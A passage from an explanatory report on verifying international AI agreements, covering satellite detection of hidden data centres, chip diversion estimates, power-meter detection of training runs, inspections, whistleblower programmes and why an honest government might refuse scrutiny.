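The formula assumes that searchers never report a programme that does not exist, but in Iraq they did. It also treats all search methods as a single search. Two independent methods that each have a 50% chance of success would together find 75% of hidden programmes. But if the disguises that defeat one method also defeat the other, using both would still find only 50%.

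### Estimates of how much a state could hide

Researchers have estimated how large a secret AI project could be before outsiders would notice it, but they have not published a tested probability of detecting one.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit for detection by satellite at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, for a data centre that nobody is trying to hide. This figure relies on a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

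Larger sites are easier to detect partly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers. A cooling tower would be unusual on a building that small, since only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have one. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a shipping container.

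A secret training run the size of Kimi K3's would need about 10 megawatts, so even an undisguised site would be close to the smallest that Clymer's software could find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is actively concealing them, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They also use chip sales to set a rough upper bound on the number of hidden chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten then subtract others that could probably be traced, which leaves something like a million unaccounted for.

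The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how China might divert chips before an agreement with the United States. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that a competent effort starting a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The central estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That would be 1.4% or less only if the world had more than 100 million, so the estimate is for a future with far more compute. It also assumes that the United States carries out the group's other policies well. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

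The chance of detection also depends on when the search begins. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a data centre on the seabed would be hard to detect once it was running. Its construction would be easier to notice, because few companies make the pressure vessels and anyone can follow the ships that lay power cables.

A state may not need a hidden data centre to keep a powerful model secret. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three ways China might handle its most powerful model. It could release the model with little interference, give access first to ministries and trusted companies, or keep it inside laboratories and ministries so that outsiders hear only rumours. In that last case, a well-known company could train the model in a well-known data centre. Satellite images would show the building but not what was trained there,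 so outsiders would probably need China's cooperation or someone on the inside to learn about the model.

### Six ways to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. They drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews. They argue that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected.

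| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Secrets at risk | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips record traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Some features exist, but not securely enough | Models, data and code, if the analysis leaks | Tamper with the chips or hide a backdoor in the design |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Engineers still have to design and test them | Models, data and code, if the device leaks | Disguise forbidden work as declared work |
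| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices check whether the declared work adds up | Not ready, but could suit existing chips | How hard a site works, and when | Change the pattern of work, or declare work designed to pass the checks |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Nearly ready | Whatever the employee knows, unless the rules keep reports narrow | Use few people and choose loyal ones |
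| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready | Whatever staff let slip | Train staff to lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Already in use | Anything the agencies can reach | Ordinary counter-intelligence |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The other three layers need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

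One technical layer of inspection could be a power meter that detects AI training. While a large model trains, its chips alternate about once a second between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. Answering users' questions produces no such rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter outside the operator's control and used a method from sonar to follow the rhythm as it drifted. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings.

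They then tried eight ways to hide training. Only one worked well: varying the amount of work drastically from one step to the next. It hid up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. If an analyst thought secret training at a site was 20% likely, a day without an alarm would lower that estimate to about 3%.

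These results come from simulated data, not a real data centre. Other work with a similar rhythm could set off the alarm. The daily false-alarm rate was 0.1%, so inspectors who metered 1,000 innocent sites would get about one false alarm a day. The meter also works only at sites that inspectors already know about, and cannot tell permitted training from forbidden training.

Inspectors could deal with that last problem by accounting for every chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes data centres that would keep a register of their work. Inspectors would check the register, partly by rerunning some of the work, and then see whether the remaining computing time was enough for a forbidden run. The checks would have to be very thorough. If inspectors could account for 95% of the work at a site with 100,000 chips, the missing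 5% would equal 5,000 chips running all the time, slightly more than the 4,500 that DePue estimates for Kimi K3.

### What inspectors could do now

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged which kinds of agreement states could verify with today's technology and which they could verify after five years of serious work. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

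| Agreement | Verifiable today | Verifiable after five years' work |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or sharing chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same limit |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

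Other states could not reliably verify a Chinese promise to limit frontier training today, because they would need to check what data centres compute. One scheme from Harack and colleagues would put special monitoring hardware in data centres and run confidential checks in another data centre that both sides had inspected. Verifying limits on weapons is also politically difficult, because armed forces do not want foreigners examining their equipment.

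Experts disagree about the five-year forecast. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that estimates for hardware that rival states could trust start at two years and tens of millions of dollars, while some experts think it can't be built. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the AI Futures Project's plan, give a higher cost of single-digit billions of dollars for the first equipment, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% on the price of each new data centre.

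Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for immature technology. Inspectors could visit data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips from the factory, because they expect secret data centres to be hard to find. But states can evade chip counts too. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives cites a 2024 investigation by The Information into chip smuggling. When smugglers heard an inspection was coming, they copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

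Short-notice visits would leave less time for such tricks. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site in any other member state, which cannot refuse, but Scher points out that no country has ever done so. If governments are too reluctant to use such a right, it may deter some cheating but will not produce evidence.

Insiders could reveal what instruments miss. Scher suggests paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does, and offering asylum to their families. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

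The chance that an insider will expose a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person independently had a 1% chance of giving convincing evidence in a given year, a project with 50 people would have a 39% chance of exposure within a year, and one with 500 would have a 99% chance. But a state would choose loyal people and watch them closely, which could make the chances far lower. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed many more than 500 people and still went 17 years without a major defection.

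### Warning instead of limits

An agreement could provide much of this evidence without limiting anyone's training. Daley considers one in which China and the United States would declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint technical body would compare them with lists of chips. If it found a discrepancy, it could ask for access. Each country would get some warning of what the other was doing.

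An outsider trying to find out whether China is holding back would learn more from such an agreement than from a promise to slow down. The agreement would show how much compute China had and how much of it went into large training runs. If a large share of suitable chips stayed idle even though developers wanted to use them, it would be hard to dispute that China was holding back.

A state could still evade the agreement by dividing a run among several companies or countries. The UN board makes a similar point about renting data centres abroad. More efficient training methods would also let a developer stay below the reporting limit and still build a model that the limit was meant to catch. Daley adds that a country that expects a lasting advantage from being first has little reason to warn its rival.

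The larger drawback of inspection is that it can expose secrets. Records of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, where it is short of equipment and which sites do military work. Better AI would help inspectors detect cheating, but it would also help them infer secrets from harmless-looking records. Daley expects a cycle in which a government that fears spying hands over less information, its rival becomes less certain and asks for more, and the first government takes the request as confirmation of its fear.

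Negotiators faced a similar dispute over nuclear tests in 1963. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. The numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept, not a calculation of how many inspections it would take to catch a secret test. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

### Why an honest government might refuse

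Baker and colleagues note that states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of cheating, as they do with nuclear weapons. This inference is risky when a government fears outside scrutiny for other reasons. A ruler who keeps power by controlling information might reject both private interviews between foreigners and scientists and a channel for citizens to report on the state, even while keeping every promise about AI. As with Iraq's evasiveness, the refusal would then be only weak evidence of cheating. Democracies may refuse too, because American companies and armed forces also have secrets to protect.

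The layers closest to ready are therefore the ones an authoritarian government has most reason to reject. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but they weaken the state's control over what its people say. A power meter reveals much less about politics, but engineers have not yet shown that one works at a real data centre. Once they have, other governments could offer China a choice of methods. If it turned down interviews but accepted meters and chip counts, fear of scrutiny would be a reasonable explanation for the refusal. That explanation would be weaker if it turned down every method, though it might still be refusing meters to protect commercial or military secrets. The Soviet government was at least as secretive as China's, but in 1986 it let American scientists put seismometers near its main nuclear test site.
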